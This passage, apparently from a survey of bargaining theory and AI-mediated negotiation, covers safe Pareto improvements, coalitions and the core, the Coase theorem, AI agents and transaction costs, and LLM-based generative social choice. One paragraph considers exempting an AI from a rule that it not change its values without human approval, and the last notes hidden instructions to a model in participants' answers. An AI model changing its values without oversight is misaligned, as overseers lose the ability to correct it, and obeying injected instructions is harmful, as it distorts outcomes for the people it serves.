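A larger agreement space can weaken the guarantee. If the café could also sign over its premises to the bakery, in an efficient deal worth 150 to the bakery and −50 to the café, the café's lowest efficient payoff would be −50. The method would then guarantee the café no more than it gets from conflict.

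The result depends on several other assumptions:

- *Beliefs.* Each player is certain that the other won't respond to the added fallbacks by making its own set less favourable.
- *Transparency.* Each program can read the other's code and work out how it would have responded to different programs.
- *Timing.* The players choose their programs independently and submit them simultaneously.
- *Information.* Everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

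The first assumption is the most doubtful. A player may react to a crude signal, such as whether the other player uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does. DiGiovanni also acknowledges in the agenda that the published algorithm needs repair, because it offers the fallback even to a player that has become more aggressive in renegotiation, so such a player has little to lose. Offering the fallback only if the other player hasn't done this appears to solve the problem, but nobody has confirmed it formally. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, although this too needs checking.

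### The missing comparison

DiGiovanni's agenda summarises a gap that Oesterheld has pointed out in the justification for SPIs. An SPI that improves on the parties' default strategies isn't necessarily better than every other strategy they could use.

Suppose the bakery's default is to let its representative bargain freely. An SPI that replaces conflict with a result worth 0 improves on this default whatever the representative demands. But the bakery could also order its representative to insist on 60, and if it thinks the café will probably give way, it may prefer that order to both the default and the SPI. This is possible because the SPI is safe only compared with bargaining freely.

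One response is to define the improvement for every program a party might use, including one that insists on 60. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this by letting any program serve as the default, so the bakery could issue its order and still renegotiate after a clash. This solves the problem only to the extent that their assumptions hold. One of Oesterheld's own suggestions is that a party adopt a surrogate goal first and consider its other commitments afterwards.

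An early commitment can rule out that order of decisions. DiGiovanni gives the example of AI developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval. The rule is meant to keep the system safe, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach a human. He suggests an exception for such cases, and plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs. His evidence that models reason poorly about the subject is so far only anecdotal, so the case for SPIs is still theoretical.

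## Agreements among many parties

Most of the negotiations described so far have two sides, and each side compares a proposal with having no agreement. With three parties, a proposal can also fail because two of them prefer a deal between themselves. Among n parties there are 2^n possible groups, or *coalitions*, counting the empty one. This comes to more than a million for 20 parties and more than 10^30 for 100, and each coalition may have a large agreement space of its own.

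Some agreements need everybody's consent, which is harder to get when there are more parties. Suppose a developer needs ten neighbouring plots and would gain 80 from owning all of them. Each owner's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, and only the owner knows it. Together the plots are worth 50 to their owners on average, so the sale is almost always worthwhile. But the developer can afford to offer each owner only 8, and the chance that all ten accept is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 100 owners and a gain of 800, the chance is about two in ten billion.

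Owners can block the development even when everybody knows what the plots are worth. If each plot is worth 5 and the developer has already bought nine, the owner of the tenth can demand almost 80. A developer who expects such a *hold-out* may never start buying.

### The core

A division of the gains is in the *core* if no coalition could leave and make all of its members better off. When the parties can pay each other, let v(S) be the total that coalition S can secure alone and x_i the amount that party i receives. The division is in the core if the parties can afford it together and, for every coalition S,

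Σ x_i (over the members of S) ≥ v(S).

With two parties, this adds nothing to von Neumann and Morgenstern's two conditions from the first section. With three, the core can be empty. Suppose any two of the bakery, the café and a florist can run a festival stall that earns 100, and including the third doesn't raise the earnings. If the bakery and the café take 50 each, the florist can offer the café 60 and keep 40. The bakery can then offer the florist 50, and so on without end.

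No division is stable, because a stable division would have to give each of the three pairs at least 100. Adding these three requirements counts each party twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, but the stall earns only 100.

Finding a new deal can make a stable division possible or rule one out. If the three found a project worth 150 that needed all of them, they could share it equally and no pair would gain by leaving. But if somebody then discovered a deal worth 110 to any pair, a stable division would need a total of 165, and the core would be empty again.

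### The Coase argument and its empty-core objection

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts privately if bargaining is cheap enough. Suppose smoke from a bakery costs a neighbouring laundry 40, and a filter would cost 10. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the bakery buys the filter. If the bakery has a right to smoke, the laundry pays it between 10 and 40 to install one. The filter goes in either way, and the legal right affects only who pays. On this view, *transaction costs* prevent such deals in practice. These are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the result.

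Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen objected in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981) that the argument can fail with three or more parties, even if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose the bakery and the café both have smoking ovens and no filter exists. The laundry earns 100 in clean air, 88 if one oven smokes and 60 if both do. Each oven earns its owner 10 if run separately, but the two owners could earn 30 in total by running the ovens as a joint business.

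| Coalition | What it can secure if anyone may smoke | What it can secure if smoking needs the laundry's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery alone, or café alone | 10 | 0 |
| Bakery and café | 30 | 0 |
| Laundry alone | 60 | 100 |
| Laundry and one oven owner | 88 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

The best outcome is clean air, which is worth 100 in total. If the laundry has the right to clean air, it keeps the 100 and no coalition can improve on that. If anyone may smoke, the three pairs must receive at least 30, 88 and 88. Each party belongs to two pairs, so a stable division would need at least half the sum of these amounts, or 103, which is more than the 100 available.

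Suppose the laundry pays each oven owner 15 to stop and keeps 70. The laundry and the bakery could do better by dropping the café and sharing 88 between themselves, for example as 72 and 16. The café would then earn 10 from its own oven, so it could offer the bakery 18 of the 30 they would earn from a joint business. That would leave the laundry with 60, and it would be ready to make both of them a new offer. The legal right therefore determines whether any agreement is stable, as well as affecting who pays.

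The parties could stop the cycle with a contract that forbids further deals, but the result would depend on who signed first. The three would earn 98 in total instead of 100 if the laundry and the bakery signed first, and 90 if the two oven owners did.

### Will AI agents make bargaining cheap?

Software might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. For this reason, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. Classic bargaining models assume that the parties are in a hurry, but an agent is limited more by computing power than by time. It can negotiate with many sellers at once, start earlier and continue for longer. Their example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027.

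Cheap agents could also make it practical to use procedures that are too laborious for people. The Gale–Shapley procedure, which paired shippers with carriers in the freight tournament, requires each participant to rank all possible partners. Few people would rank thousands of employers, but an agent could do it from a written description of what its user wants. How well this works depends on how complicated the user's wishes are. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of features, and small errors in describing them can add up.

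When everyone uses an agent, they may get in each other's way. Suppose 100 job seekers each apply to five of 100 employers, and each employer reads five applications on average. If agents make applying effortless, everyone may apply everywhere, and each employer then has 100 applications to read. An application also no longer shows that the applicant particularly wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and suggest that platforms may have to charge for messages or limit them.

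Sellers can also respond by making their prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between shops, although many economists had expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

The measured results they cite concern separate steps in a transaction. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found that job seekers interviewed by an AI system could have better outcomes than those interviewed by people, and Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) found that algorithmic help with writing résumés increased hiring. Neither result shows that agents can help a large group reach a joint agreement. The ContractSim experiments showed that even with two parties, more agreements need not mean better ones.

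*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, presents the boldest version of the argument. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that has detailed information about their preferences. If a child on some street has asthma, the family's agent could announce a price for letting diesel trucks through, and a delivery company's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. The essay contains no measurements of such a system.

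Krier proposes several remedies for hold-outs. In one, homeowners facing a developer form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says that members do best by entering their true minimum, because everyone is paid the same clearing price and a member who exaggerates risks losing the deal.

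This does not hold in general. Suppose nine owners would each accept 2 for their plots and the tenth would accept 8. If nobody can be forced to sell and all receive the same price, the price must be at least 8 per plot, or 80 in total. A developer who could pay at most 60 would refuse, although the plots are worth only 26 to their owners. If the developer could pay 100, the tenth owner would gain by claiming to need 9 or 10. The club reduces the number of negotiations, but owners still have an incentive to misstate what their plots are worth to them.

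Another remedy is to tax owners on the prices they claim. At a rate of 1% a year, an owner who blocks a project by valuing a house at $10 million would owe $100,000 annually. Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the wider public for the benefits it would have received, such as cheaper housing. These rules would discourage hold-outs, but owners would have to pay for a veto that was previously free. Someone would also have to estimate the public's loss, and the people claiming that loss could exaggerate it, as owners can with their prices.

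Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who starts with which rights. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money, so the starting rights affect the outcome as well as the distribution of wealth. Krier wants courts and democratic politics to assign these rights, and the state to enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks outright. He also suggests subsidised agents for people who cannot afford them.

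Readers raised further objections in comments on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because people willing to bear them reveal how much they care. Another expected bottlenecks as bargaining increased, and doubted that suppliers would find it worthwhile to bargain with every consumer. A third worried that the owner of a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces it. Nobody in the discussion offered data to settle these objections.

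Making bargaining easier would not solve the problem of the empty core, because the numbers in the table of coalitions already leave out the time and effort of bargaining. Agents that can form a coalition instantly can abandon it just as quickly, so the three neighbours would still need some way to bind themselves to an agreement.

### When each party can search alone

Adding parties does not always make a good agreement harder to find. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies agents so far apart in the universe that they cannot communicate or affect each other's surroundings, but who may still care about what happens elsewhere. If they make decisions in similar ways, one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. Treutlein treats the choice of a joint plan as a bargaining problem, although the agents never actually bargain.

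The important assumption is that preferences are *additively separable*. If a_j is what agent j does, and u_ij(a_j) is what that action is worth to agent i, then agent i's total utility is

u_i = u_i1(a_1) + u_i2(a_2) + … + u_in(a_n).

The value of one agent's action to anyone does not depend on what the others do. Each agent therefore has its own set of utility combinations it can produce for everybody. The group's feasible set consists of all sums made by taking one combination from each agent's set.

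Now suppose the agents have agreed on a weight w_i for each agent's utility and want to maximise the weighted total. They can regroup it by who acts:

Σ_i w_i u_i = Σ_j [Σ_i w_i u_ij(a_j)].

The bracket for agent j contains only j's action, so each agent can maximise its own bracket without consulting the others. Ten agents with 1,000 possible actions each have 10^30 joint plans, but they can find the best one by checking 1,000 actions each, or 10,000 in all.

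In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend them on Alice's goal or Bob's. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for every unit spent on her goal. Bob gets √(2s) from each person who spends s units on his goal, so the returns diminish separately for each spender.

| | Alice spends on Bob's goal | Bob spends on Bob's goal | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
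|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| Different weights | 3.7 | 0 | 11.3 | 2.72 |

In the second row, Alice and Bob maximise the same weighted total, in which Bob's utility counts about 1.9 times as much as Alice's. In the third, Alice gives Bob's utility a larger weight and Bob gives his own utility no weight. Alice is as well off as before, but Bob gets less than he would without cooperating. Treutlein proves that common positive weights always lead to a Pareto-optimal result, and that if the edges of the agents' individual sets are smooth, different weights never do.

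The agents still have to agree on the weights, which is the original bargaining problem in another form. For the Nash solution, each agent's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so the agents must know the outcome before they can calculate the weights. They also need a rule for breaking ties if several actions maximise the same bracket.

One simple proposal is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then add them up. Treutlein gives an example with four outcomes, worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2) to two agents. The utilities already vary equally, and (−1, 3) has the largest sum. But it gives the first agent 1 less than (0, 0), which the agents would have reached by pursuing their own goals, so the first agent has no reason to take part. Treutlein prefers to choose a bargaining solution first and derive the weights on the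 agents' utilities from it.

Even then, a coalition may want to leave. In a three-agent example, the Nash solution gives the agents 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The first two can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, because the third benefits a lot from their help and can do little for them in return. A stable agreement exists in this example, with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3.

Treutlein proves that the core is never empty if preferences are additively separable and any coalition considering leaving expects the others to cooperate efficiently among themselves in the way that is worst for it. Preferences in the festival stall and smoking oven examples are not additively separable. For example, the first smoking oven costs the laundry 12, but the second costs it another 28.

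The result also depends on what a departing agent expects. In another example, the third agent gets 15 if everyone pursues their own goals, but only 5 if the first two cooperate with each other and get 8 each. If the third agent expects the others to stop cooperating when it leaves, it will demand 15, and the first two will demand 8 each. No plan provides all three amounts, so the core is empty.

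Separability excludes some common preferences, such as caring about the average well-being in the universe. Caring about the total is separable because the contributions from different places can be added up. The assumption will often fail on a single street, where one business's plans usually change the value of another's.

### Choosing among all possible statements

In some negotiations, a group has to agree on a text. Voting theory usually starts from a short list of options, as in the 2016 Brexit referendum, where the ballot offered no compromise. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) treat every possible statement on a topic as an option. They aim to find a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents the range of opinion in a group.

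No procedure can read every statement, so theirs relies on two kinds of query:

- A *discriminative query* asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A *generative query* takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible.

Suppose four people would rate one statement 6, 6, 1 and 0, and another 4, 4, 4 and 3. For r = 2, the first statement is better, because its second-highest rating is 6 rather than 4. For r = 4, the second is better, because its lowest rating is 3 rather than 0. Raising r thus shifts the choice from statements that suit a few people very well towards statements that suit more people moderately well.

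Fish and colleagues want the slate to satisfy *balanced justified representation*. With 100 people and five statements, it must be possible to assign 20 people to each statement so that there is no group of 20 or more who all rate their assigned statements below some rating θ but would all rate one other statement at least θ. The other statement can be any text, including one nobody has written.

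The procedure that achieves this is short:

1. Use a generative query to find the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among the people who remain.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who like it most, assign them to it and remove them.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

To see why it works, suppose a group of 20 had such a complaint, and consider the first round in which the procedure removed one of them. All 20 were still present at the start of that round, so the procedure could have chosen their preferred statement, whose 20th-best rating was at least θ. It must therefore have chosen a statement whose 20th-best rating was at least as high. Everyone it removed in that round, including the member of the group, rated their assigned statement at θ or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

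Like the core, this condition requires that no large enough group can propose something better for itself, but it is weaker because the same threshold θ must apply to every member of the group. If two members rate their assigned statements 5 and 3 and would rate another one 6 and 4, both prefer the other statement, but no single θ separates the old ratings from the new ones. Fish and colleagues show that there may be no slate that also rules out complaints of this kind.

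For 100 people, the procedure needs five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones, however many statements are possible. The generative query carries out the search through the space of texts, and the proof assumes that it does this perfectly. A language model can read only a limited amount at once. If each generative query can cover at most an eighth of the people, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the size of the population, reaching about seven million for 1,000 people and five statements.

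That worst case requires a huge supply of statements that each appeal to one arbitrary set of people and nobody else. When opinions have more structure, random samples of people are enough. The sample size does not depend on the size of the population, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so the samples may still have to be large.

### The pilot on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy, using the language model GPT-4o to answer the queries. One hundred US residents described their views in their own words and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The model's predictions of ratings withheld from it were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

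The model was worse at generative queries. When given a single prompt, it did not respond properly to the number r, so the researchers instead grouped people with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five final statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but favoured keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then had 100 new people rate the statements, and assigned 20 people to each so as to give the highest average rating. They compared the slate with one that GPT-4o wrote when simply given all the answers and asked for five statements.

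| | Slate from the procedure | Slate from a single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint | 5 | 9 |

The procedure did slightly better on every measure. The last row counts complaints that involve a statement from the rival slate, and a violation would need a group of 20. This is encouraging, but five rival statements are a very small test of a guarantee about all possible texts.

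Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) no longer assume perfect queries in their follow-up paper, also titled *Generative Social Choice*. They prove that their version of the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the statements for the nine should take up 90% of the words.

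Their program, PROSE, needs only texts that people have written and a word limit. It beat four simpler methods on four datasets from drug reviews and an online deliberation about improving a city. Boehmer and colleagues used a language model to estimate how satisfied the writers would be, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the ratings in the abortion pilot.

### One statement for everyone

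The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, searches for one statement that a whole group can endorse, whereas a slate of five conflicting statements describes a disagreement without settling it. As Fish and colleagues describe it, a language model trained for the task writes candidate statements, and the system predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then combines the rankings using a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze. In the experiments, participants preferred the resulting statements to those proposed by human mediators.

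Combining rankings can lead to the same kind of cycle as in the festival stall example. Suppose three people rank statements A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A voting rule can still pick a winner, but whichever statement it picks, a majority would prefer another.

The experiments with the Habermas Machine measured whether people liked a common statement, and the abortion pilot measured whether each person felt accurately described by one of several statements, so their results are not directly comparable. A parliament that must pass one law needs a common text, but a text that everyone accepts may say little. Boehmer and colleagues cite work by De and colleagues (2025) as another attempt to write a single consensus statement, but they continue to work with slates themselves.

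Neither method binds anyone to act. Participants in the abortion pilot had little reason to misrepresent their views, but in a negotiation over money or law they could exaggerate them, or hide instructions to the language model in their answers. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which participants vote on each other's statements as well as the slate. They would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough subset of them grounds for complaint. This check does not require trusting the model, but it covers only statements that participants have written.
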